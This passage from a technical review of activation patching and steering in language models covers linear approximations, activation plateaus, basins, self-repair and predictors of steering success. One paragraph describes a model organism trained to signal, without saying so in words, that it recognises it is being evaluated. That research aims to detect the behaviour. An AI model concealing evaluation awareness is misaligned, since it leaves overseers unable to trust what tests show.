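Researchers have to measure how far a real model departs from linearity. In the dose experiment by Hu and colleagues, four times the average effect of the quarter-size edit is 93% of the full edit's effect. The agreement is good, but only ten blocks remained after the edited layer, and an average can hide larger errors on individual prompts.

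It also helps to predict logits and not probabilities, because no first-order prediction can reproduce the single-peaked probability curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

### One linear map for many prompts

The first-order prediction above needs a new gradient for each prompt. Averaging the Jacobians over many prompts gives a single map that a researcher can reuse, but adds a second kind of error.

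Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, bound both errors for a related problem. They start from adapters, which are small trained changes to a model's weights, and look for activation edits that would have the same effect. If s is the vector of adapter strengths, the error of the first-order estimate at a given layer is at most

½ · (total curvature) · ‖s‖²

where the total curvature adds up, over the entries of the activation, the largest size of each entry's matrix of second derivatives for strengths between zero and s. For the average Jacobian, the mean squared error over prompts is at most

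L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between any two activations in the data and Q is the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes as the activation moves.

They expand in the strength of a weight change, so the first bound doesn't apply to a directional patch, although it has the same form as the ½K‖e‖² above. The second relies on a general fact about averages and would also hold for an averaged Jacobian of the later layers. Neither gives a usable number for a large model, because finding the largest curvature takes too much computation. Kunda and colleagues instead trained their combined adapters to keep easier-to-compute proxies for the curvature small, and report that this made the first-order steering vectors more accurate.

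The Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses an averaged map to convert an activation into scores for words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes it as replacing all the layers after the chosen one with their averaged Jacobian. A simpler method, the logit lens, skips those layers and keeps only the direct effect. The Jacobian lens also includes an average of the indirect effects.

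The same map can predict the effect of an edit. In the ReLU block, if the unit is above its threshold on a third of prompts, its average slope is one third. For the receiver with w·h = 0.5, the averaged map therefore predicts that the edit of 0.3 adds 0.1u and the edit of 1.0 adds 0.33u. The smaller edit actually adds nothing, and the larger one adds 0.5u. For the larger edit, the averaged map is closer than the receiver's own gradient, which predicts no change. But the averaged map gives the same prediction for every prompt, so it can't be used to identify the prompts on which a given edit would cross the threshold.

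Donnelly and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens only for reading activations, so their results provide little evidence about edits. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a special symbol when it recognised that it was being evaluated, without mentioning the evaluation in words, and checked whether the symbol could be predicted from earlier activations. None of 22 Jacobian lens readouts predicted it reliably. Ten linear probes and a third method based on a trained question-answering model also failed, so the result doesn't show that averaging caused the lens to fail.

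### How much do edits grow?

The carried edit fades relative to the stream while the responses to it can build up. The measurements so far mostly show growth overall.

Vardhan and Teja compared two kinds of perturbation in Pythia-410M. Angular perturbations rotated the activation in a random direction and kept its length, while magnitude perturbations changed only the length. Both kinds had an initial length of 5, in layers where activations were typically 15 to 25 long. The table gives the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations.

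| Layer | Angular | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (first perturbed layer) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 (last perturbed layer) | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| 23 (final layer) | 123.8 | 38.9 |

From the first row to the last, the distances grow by factors of 24.8 and 7.8. These factors overstate the effect of a single edit, because Vardhan and Teja perturbed every token at every layer from 8 to 15. Eight perturbations of length 5 in the same direction would add up to 40 even if the model didn't respond. The growth after layer 15, when the perturbations had stopped, is more informative, at a factor of 3.4 for angular perturbations and 3.1 for magnitude ones.

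Even that growth in distance is probably due in part to the stream getting longer. Two vectors can't be 123.8 apart unless their average length is at least 61.9, so at least one of the two streams was much longer than 25 by the final layer. If the distance and the stream's length both triple, the distance hasn't grown relative to the stream.

A perturbation that makes a larger difference at the end can do less harm to a particular ability. The angular perturbations raised the prediction loss by 3.76 and the magnitude ones by 0.70. But accuracy at choosing between verb forms such as "run" and "runs" fell by 1.6 percentage points under angular perturbations and by 20.4 under magnitude ones. Vardhan and Teja saw different patterns in models that use RMSNorm, the simpler form of normalisation found in the Llama and Qwen families, so these comparisons may not carry over to most current open models.

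In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of a single-layer edit. They trained steering vectors for roles such as mathematician and doctor, then added a vector to the last prompt token's activation at the middle layer. The angle between the steered and unsteered activations at that token grew from about 12 degrees at the edited layer to over 40 degrees at the final layer.

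Lengthening two vectors by the same factor increases the distance between them but not the angle. If the skip connections had carried the edit forward and no later layer had responded to it, doubling the stream's length would have reduced the angle to about 6 degrees. Later layers' responses therefore probably account for most of the final difference. However, Zeng and colleagues trained these vectors to change the model's answers, and they report no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

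Neither study shows whether the growing difference is still related to the concept. The total difference can grow even as the coordinate along d returns to the value it would have had without the edit. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes such a return in a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining it over many steps. After the model's representation of time in this process was edited at layer 6, probes in the final blocks gave almost the same readings as in the unedited run, unless the edit had set an extreme value.

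### Why separate effects need not add up

The first-order prediction for two edits made together is the sum of the predictions for each. Actual effects often don't add this way, and this can happen even in a linear network if one site feeds into another. In the two-block example, freezing either block's output at its unedited value removes 0.5 of the patch's effect on the logit difference. Freezing both outputs also removes only 0.5, because the two blocks lie on the same path.

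Thresholds and other nonlinearities produce interactions even between parts of a single vector. In the ReLU block above, w·h = 0.5 for the receiver and w·g = 1.5 for the donor. If half of this gap lies along the concept direction and half in the rest of the activation, patching either half into the receiver raises w·h to 1.0, exactly at the threshold, and the block adds nothing. Patching both adds 0.5u. In the opposite direction, putting either half of the receiver's value into the donor's run removes the entire 0.5u, so the measured effect of the concept direction depends on which run is patched.

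Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction as the difference between these two measurements:

INT = [Y(donor) − Y(donor, patched from receiver)] − [Y(receiver, patched from donor) − Y(receiver)]

In the toy case, measuring Y along u, this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. They also prove that for smooth later layers

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ K

where δ_M is the change in the patched component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and K is again the largest curvature. They state the result for components such as attention heads, but the algebra also covers a directional patch, with the edit as δ_M and all other differences between the two streams as δ_B. Choosing prompts that differ in fewer ways makes δ_B smaller, and with it the possible interaction.

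In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The comparison prompts used three unrelated names. One attention head copies the correct name to the output. Patching its normal output into the run on a comparison prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, but replacing its output in the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, is −2.281. Self-repair, in which other components make up for a loss, is one possible cause of such a gap.

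The choice of test can therefore change which components look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by each measure and correlated the rankings. For verb agreement, where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. It was 0.603 for the gender-bias task of Vig and colleagues and 0.509 for the names task. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on the names task fell to 0.15. Vig and colleagues had assumed no interaction after finding that the two measures nearly agreed on sentences that differed only in "she" or "he". The 0.603 correlation suggests this assumption is unsafe for other gender prompts.

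Models built by hand can make patching look more additive than it is. Tracr, a program that compiles simple algorithms into transformer weights, gives each variable its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such models. Perpendicular subspaces don't guarantee this, because a later operation can still combine two variables, as happened in some of the other 30.

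Groups of components also interact. On the names task, 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Replacing the outputs of those 26 heads with their values from the comparison prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects were additive, replacing all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68, less than for the circuit alone. The other 118 heads therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

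Checking a single directional patch for an interaction takes a fourth forward pass, in which the receiver's coordinate is patched into the donor's run, in addition to the usual three. Checking two patches means making them separately and then together. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of edits. Ten edits form 1,013 groups of two or more, and 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³.

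## When do later layers undo the edit?

A patch can have the right direction and a sensible size and still leave the output almost unchanged. Sometimes the edited activation is still on an activation plateau, where later layers hardly respond until the edit passes a threshold. In other cases, later layers add something to the residual stream that offsets the edit, which researchers call self-repair when the edit is an ablation.

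### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (*Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, 2024) tested how far they could push a real activation before the model's predictions changed. They ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small and, near the start of the model, rotated the last token's activation towards random directions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they replaced the real activations with random vectors, they found no such flat region.

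Adding one natural gap rotates an activation much less than that. If the gap is a seventh of the activation's length, as in Zhou's measurements, and perpendicular to the activation, the rotation is about 8 degrees. This is only a rough guide because Zhou measured a different model at much later layers, but a patch of natural size at an early layer could easily stay on the plateau.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that rotating towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than rotating towards a random vector with the same covariance. They took this as a sign that models are more sensitive along directions that carry meaning. Heimersheim later added a note that follow-up work from September 2024 had made him less confident, because differences between the baselines may explain much of the gap. He doesn't question the plateaus themselves in the note.

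Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations from one prompt towards another. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with

A + α(B − A)

where A and B are the activations from two prompts and α runs from 0 to 1, so that α = 1 is a full patch. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". As α rose, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed close to its value for the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to its value for the second. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions and suggest that prompts with similar meanings share one. Each curve is relative to its own total change, so a straight line can describe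 a small movement within one region.

Another pair with a jump ended in "to call her" and "to call him". The model's top predictions were "mom" and a full stop, respectively. The jump may reflect grammar as much as gender, because "her" can introduce a noun and "him" can't.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models had almost straight curves. The plateaus therefore depend on training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

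### How small changes fade over many layers

Plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the edit and the measurement. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, attribute the effect mainly to the MLP layers, based on their own observations and earlier experiments. In GPT-2 Large, freezing the MLP outputs while moving between two prompts removes the plateaus, whereas freezing the attention outputs has little effect.

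A toy calculation shows how a mild effect in each layer can add up. Let s be the activation's position between A and B, with A at 0 and B at 1, and suppose that each layer changes s to 3s² − 2s³. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves any other value between 0 and 1 towards the nearer end.

| Position after the edit | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 7% | 0.05% |
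| 40% | 35% | 28% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 90% |
| 75% | 84% | 93% | 99.95% |

After four layers, an edit that covers a quarter of the distance has almost disappeared, while one that covers three quarters works as well as a full patch. Because the gradient at A is zero, the first-order prediction from that point misses this difference, as it did with the ReLU threshold.

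In a real model, the skip connections carry the edit forward. If the final activation hardly changes, later layers must have diluted the edit or added roughly its opposite.

The number of remaining layers may also explain why Hu and colleagues found no plateau, since only ten blocks followed their edit. Researchers who patch an early layer have more reason to try several edit sizes before concluding that a direction is unused.

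### Do concept directions break the plateau sooner?

The theory that led to these experiments predicts that the threshold depends on the direction of the change. If it were the same in all directions, small patches would be uninformative. Networks are thought to store more features than they have dimensions by giving features directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Every active feature then produces small unwanted coordinates along the directions of many others. To compute reliably, later layers need to ignore this interference and still respond to a real change in one feature.

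Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Their procedure compares two concept directions with mixtures of the two:

1. Take the last-token activations of 30 five-token web passages at layer 2.
2. Rotate each activation towards one direction, keeping its length fixed, and record how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves.
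3. Find the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation at which the median movement reaches a threshold.
4. Repeat this for the other direction and for mixtures of the two.

The threshold is half the largest movement that the less effective direction produces on its own, so both directions will reach it. An earlier version used one threshold for all directions, which didn't work because sensitivity varied too much across directions, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure.

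If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions, and φ sets the mixture, the angle α for the mixture should satisfy

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. At p = 2 it is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, so only the total size of the edit matters. As p grows, the curve approaches a square, and in the limit each direction has an independent threshold.

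For two equally sensitive directions in equal parts, the equation reduces to

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁

If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the even mixture breaks it at these angles:

| p | Plateau-breaking angle of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| No upper limit | 45.0° |

A value of p above 2 therefore means that the mixture has to go further than either direction alone or, when the two directions differ in sensitivity, further than we would expect from their separate angles at p = 2.

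Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 concept directions from differences of means: 14 for concepts such as gender and wealth, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs of directions with a cosine below 0.1. They also tried sparse autoencoder directions and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for small edits with large effects on later layers.

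| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Difference of means between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Uniformly random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

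The directions from random texts are the most useful control. They have the covariance of real activations but no consistent concept, so high variance alone can't explain the result for concept directions. The MELBO result is weaker evidence because its interval almost reaches 2 and the method selects directions for their effect on later layers.

When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They repeated the test of concept directions in Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi models, at later layers, and with other measures and texts, and median p stayed between 2.11 and 2.50.

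The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, the mixture needs only about 5% more rotation, measured by the sine of the angle. The effect may be small because the directions are imperfect estimates of the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave p between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave p between 2.3 and 2.6. But that network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so the match with the language models may be a coincidence.

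One argument against p = 2 is that the response would then depend on a quadratic function of the edit, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the stream has dimensions. Such a function can't favour a larger number of features over all their mixtures. A value above 2 removes this limit but doesn't prove that the network corrects errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might instead come from general robustness, or from later layers moving unusual activations back towards those typical of real text. In preliminary work, they also found directions with high p that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a concept direction.

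These results complicate comparisons with random controls. Concept directions tend to leave the plateau at smaller angles than random ones, so an edit along a concept direction may cross the threshold while a random edit of the same length does not. The concept edit would then have a large effect and the random edit almost none, even if a slightly longer random edit would also have changed the output. Researchers can check for this by lengthening the random edit until it has an effect.

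### Basins and the choice of steering strength

Finlayson and colleagues mapped these flat regions more widely, in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin, passed every point through several layers, and measured how far the output moved per degree, which they call the speed. Different inputs end up close together in regions of low speed, which they call basins.

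When a circle passed through two real activations, each lay in its own basin, with a stretch of high speed between them. Finlayson and colleagues compared these with artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and found that pairs of artificial activations mostly shared a single basin. The height of the barrier alone separated real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984, depending on the model. An edited activation can therefore have ordinary averages and variances and still be in a region that activations from real text don't reach.

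Low speed shows that a region is compressed relative to the rest of the circle, but not that later layers return an activation to where it started. An experiment by Finlayson and colleagues comes closer to showing a return. They inserted artificial activations, and the next layers often shortened them, although real activations usually get longer. Over further layers, the artificial activations' growth approached that of real ones. This suggests that they moved towards more natural regions, but an activation could regain a normal growth rate without regaining any particular concept.

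On this account, steering works when it moves an activation into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they steered only the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the later tokens were also in that basin. But those tokens followed the opening of a refusal, so they may have been there because of the new text rather than because the edit persisted.

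In a larger experiment, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average layer 16 activations for English and Chinese Wikipedia pages. For each token, an adaptive method searched along this vector for the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin and chose the strength that would move the activation to that point. They compared this method with the untuned vector, a single strength tuned on 1,000 tokens, and an oracle that chose the best strength for each token after seeing the results. They tested on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia and 10,000 of other web text.

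| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other text | Not Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned, fixed | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The counts cover the model's most likely next tokens, some of which, such as punctuation, are classed as neither Chinese nor non-Chinese. The paper's headline figures of 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones are relative changes on web text other than Wikipedia. Compared with the tuned strength, non-Chinese tokens fall by 1.6 percentage points on that text and Chinese tokens rise by 3.1. On Wikipedia, the changes are 0.6 and 1.0 points. All the differences are statistically significant, but most of the improvement over the untuned vector comes from ordinary tuning.

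Finlayson and colleagues call the adaptive method parameter-free, although it has a maximum strength and falls back on the tuned strength for fewer than 0.5% of tokens. They conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation, but their comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Tokens start with different coordinates along the English–Chinese direction, so any method that adapts to the token might beat a fixed strength. Setting every token's coordinate to the Chinese average would test this without using basins. The researchers describe their work as "largely exploratory" and expect the geometry to be more complicated for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. Two sentences that differ only in gender would be an example.

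### Self-repair after an ablation

Plateaus concern small departures from a real activation. Self-repair can reduce the effect of an edit that removes something important. McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 for whole layers of a language model and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

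self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed head, occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it usually made up for only part of the head's contribution. The amount of compensation varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average over many prompts can hide this variation. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism explains all self-repair.

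Part of the repair needs no later attention or MLP layer. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges everything that is left:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the correct word's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the scale falls so that S/S′ = 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation therefore makes up for more than half of the loss.

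Normalisation repairs less of the same ablation if the researcher measures a logit difference instead of a single logit. If the difference is 3 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the change is 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, so normalisation offsets only 0.05 of the lost 0.5. It multiplies the existing value, so it can restore more of a large logit than of a small difference between two logits.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They measured this on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they give about 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

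Later neurons can also produce repair when they stop cancelling part of an earlier head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, together they add 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair, but that these neurons differ between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

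Erasure of this kind should also weaken a directional patch, since later neurons that subtract 70% of any change in a coordinate would do the same to a change a researcher adds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern between neighbouring layers, where one layer reduces the effect of the layer before it.

### Is the repair already there?

Self-repair sounds like a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is opposition that already exists in the unedited model. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these explanations, because it gives only one measurement with the component and one without it. They instead changed a component by several amounts and expressed each one as a dose:

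λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the researcher writes, m is the midpoint between the values on two contrasting prompts, and Δ is the partner prompt's value minus the value on the prompt under test. The dose is +1 for the unedited value, 0 for the midpoint, and −1 for the partner's value.

Ahmad and colleagues apply the formula to the activations of neurons and similar units, but it works equally well for a coordinate along a concept direction. In the running example, masculine sentences had an average coordinate of 2.0 and feminine ones 2.5. For a typical pair, m = 2.25 and Δ is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which sentence the researcher edits.

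| Value written | Dose for the masculine sentence | Dose for the feminine sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | +1 | +1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Mean of balanced data, 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean when 90% of sentences are masculine, 2.05 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Zero | +9 | −9 |

On this scale, mean ablation with balanced data is neutral for this pair. The zero-ablation overshoot described earlier is nine times the dose of an unedited value.

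Even a balanced mean can produce large doses for individual pairs. If two prompts have coordinates of 2.00 and 2.05, the balanced mean of 2.25 gives doses of −9 and +9, because the formula divides by a contrast of only 0.05. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction in their data. Replacing a value with one from a random prompt also gives a different dose each time, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

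The main experiment asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They set these core neurons to various doses and measured how much each of 81 later units then contributed to the correct answer. Between doses of −1 and +1, 68 of the units fitted a straight line:

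E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection to them. Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative γ and acted as counterweights, opposing the core neurons. The other 16 reinforced them. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold for the model as a whole.

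In the unedited model, one Gemma neuron lowered the margin of the correct answer over the wrong one by 2.1 logits, summed over a true and a false statement. After the core neurons were set to their values from the partner statement, the same neuron raised the margin by 1.1 logits. It may be a backup that took over, or it may have a constant tendency to oppose the core neurons, which would help the correct answer once they favour the wrong one.

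Ahmad and colleagues left the doses of +0.5 and −0.5 out of the fit, and the lines also predicted the results at those doses, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 in the four models. Those doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves could have predicted them too. Beyond −1, most responses levelled off. The model's weights partly predicted γ. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with a core neuron's output tended to have a stronger connection, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82, but the alignment didn't distinguish counterweights from units that reinforce the core.

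When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the correct name, seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had found that the strongest by far suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Researchers had labelled some of the others as backups.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in three example neurons. This is consistent with the estimate of about 30%, because they swapped values instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

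Their evidence supports existing opposition as the main explanation for self-repair on these two tasks, but it doesn't establish the abstract's broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Outside GPT-2, they tested only true-or-false answers at a single token, and they acknowledge that some components elsewhere may stay inactive until an ablation switches them on.

### Telling the causes apart

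The dose experiments show almost linear responses and the plateau experiments show thresholds, but the two used different edits. Ahmad and colleagues varied a few neurons in the second half of each network, mostly within the range that contrasting prompts produce. The plateau experiments made large rotations near the start. A network could well respond linearly to the first kind of edit and have a threshold for the second.

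Testing several edit sizes in both directions can distinguish between the possible causes. Suppose a change of 1 in a coordinate would change the logit difference by 1 if later layers didn't respond.

| What later layers do | Edit of −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Always offset 70% | −0.3 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.3 |
| Offset 70%, but only after a large loss | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
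| Cancel any edit smaller than 0.75 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

An ablation that sets the edit size to −1 gives the same result, −0.3, for constant opposition and for a backup that switches on after a large loss, but other edit sizes distinguish the two. The gradient at the unedited activation correctly predicts the edit's effect under constant opposition. With the backup, it is accurate for small edits but predicts a loss from ablation more than three times the actual one.

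### Repeating the edit at later layers

If later layers remove part of an edit, a researcher can make the original edit larger or repeat it at several layers. If later layers always remove 70% of the edit, a single edit would have to be about 3.3 times as large to compensate, which may take it well outside the natural gap. Repeating the edit can keep each change smaller.

Suppose a patch raises a coordinate by 0.5 and each later block removes 30% of the remaining increase. After five blocks, 0.08 is left. Resetting the coordinate to its target after each block prevents this decay and requires adding back 0.15 each time. Repeated steering, which adds the full 0.5 after each block, would overshoot the target and eventually raise the coordinate by almost 1.7.

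Resetting the coordinate to its patched value at each later layer tests how the model behaves when those layers can't undo the edit. If the edit works under these conditions, that doesn't show a single-layer patch would have lasted. Recording the coordinate just before each reset shows how much of the change the preceding block removed.

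## What predicts whether an edit stays on target?

Resetting a coordinate after every block keeps an edit in place. A researcher who patches only once would like to know in advance whether the edit will last and do what it should. Several recent papers look for ways to predict this, but they don't all mean the same thing by success. Suppose a patch copies the queen's gender coordinate into the king's run at layer 10. It could stay on target in any of these senses:

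- The answer changes as intended: the logit difference between "she" and "he" moves towards the queen's value.
- The coordinate follows: at layer 20, the activation is about as feminine as it would be in the queen's run.
- Other concepts stay put: the activation still describes someone royal from Paris.

The normalised effect measures the change in the answer. The same formula works for the coordinate:

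persistence at layer k = (patched − receiver) / (donor − receiver)

where each term is now the concept's coordinate at layer k.

An edit can affect the output without persisting in the residual stream. If layers 10 to 19 pass the change on and then erase it, the model can still favor "she" even though the coordinate has returned to the king's value by layer 20. The coordinate can also keep its edited value without any later layer reading it.

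An edit that stays on target should move other coordinates only as far as they move between real inputs that differ in the concept. For example, changing "king" to "queen" in the input also changes which pronoun the model predicts, so a patch that leaves that prediction unchanged has failed.

### Predicting the answer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether measurements on the unedited model can predict where steering will change the answer. Billa took three measurements at each layer:

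1. Logit-lens accuracy. This is the share of prompts on which the correct word scores highest when the logit lens converts the activation to logits.
2. Probe gap. A small trained MLP corrects the activation before the same conversion. The gap is the accuracy with this correction minus the accuracy without it.
3. Perturbation sensitivity. This is the average change in the logits, per unit of distance, when ten random pushes move the activation by 1% of its length.

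Billa then took prompts whose correct answer was different from the target answer, added the difference of class means (one natural gap) at each layer in turn, and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose.

The best predictor of whether a concept would steer at all was the highest logit-lens accuracy it reached at any layer. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across 23 or 24 two-answer concepts such as Europe/Asia and metal/wood.

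Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. In Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy never exceeded 10% for 12 of the 24 concepts, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 2.4 percentage points for any of those 12. Among the other 12, the correlation was 0.52. It was 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B but 0.84 to 0.93 in the Qwen and Llama models, based on 10 to 14 concepts each. The correlation also depended on uniform prompts. When Billa compared concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not significant.

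A low score may just mean that the model can't answer the questions. On questions Gemma got wrong, the logit lens at the best layer was right at most 17% of the time, compared with 47% to 95% on those it got right. Logit-lens accuracy in a small Qwen model also predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.85. Billa takes this as a sign that different models organise concepts similarly, but the correlation would also appear if some concepts were easier for every model.

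Billa compared several rules for choosing a layer, using five other concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the rise in the target's probability, in percentage points.

| Concept | Best layer | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Word changes | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | – |
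| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Using the logit lens to choose the steering layer worked well once Billa excluded the final layer, where the lens is unreliable. But always steering at the second-to-last layer worked almost as well and needs no measurement. Two of the rows are also based on very little data, because Billa computed the word-change and analogy directions from only four and three target prompts, respectively.

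Depth also confounds the relationship between perturbation sensitivity and steering success. Across layers, their correlation ranged from −0.73 to −0.99, and for three of the five concepts it was stronger than the correlation between logit-lens accuracy and steering success. However, the residual stream grows with depth, so an edit of fixed length is relatively smaller at later layers, which are also where steering works. With depth held constant, the correlation for logit-lens accuracy was 0.51 over all five concepts, and it wasn't significant for geography alone.

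Billa uses the probe gap to explain steering failures. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the MLP probe recovered most answers from layer 1 onwards, while the logit lens began to find them only at layer 19. Billa concludes that the answer is present early in a nonlinear form that steering can't act on. A simpler possibility is that the early activation contains "Wednesday" and the MLP probe has learned which day comes next.

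The logit lens keeps only an activation's direct effect on the output, so it should predict steering best when an edit acts directly. In three models, the target word's score when the logit lens was applied to the steering vector itself correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. An edit that works mainly through how later layers respond to it could succeed even where logit-lens accuracy is zero.

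Gender had the highest peak logit-lens accuracy of the 24 concepts in Gemma, at about 50%. Billa reports a steering effect of 15.1 points for gender in the table of all concepts but 1.2 points in the discussion, and attributes the smaller figure to "she" already having a probability of about 40%. Whichever figure is right, measuring a logit difference would have avoided this ceiling on probability gains.

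### Steering emotions in images

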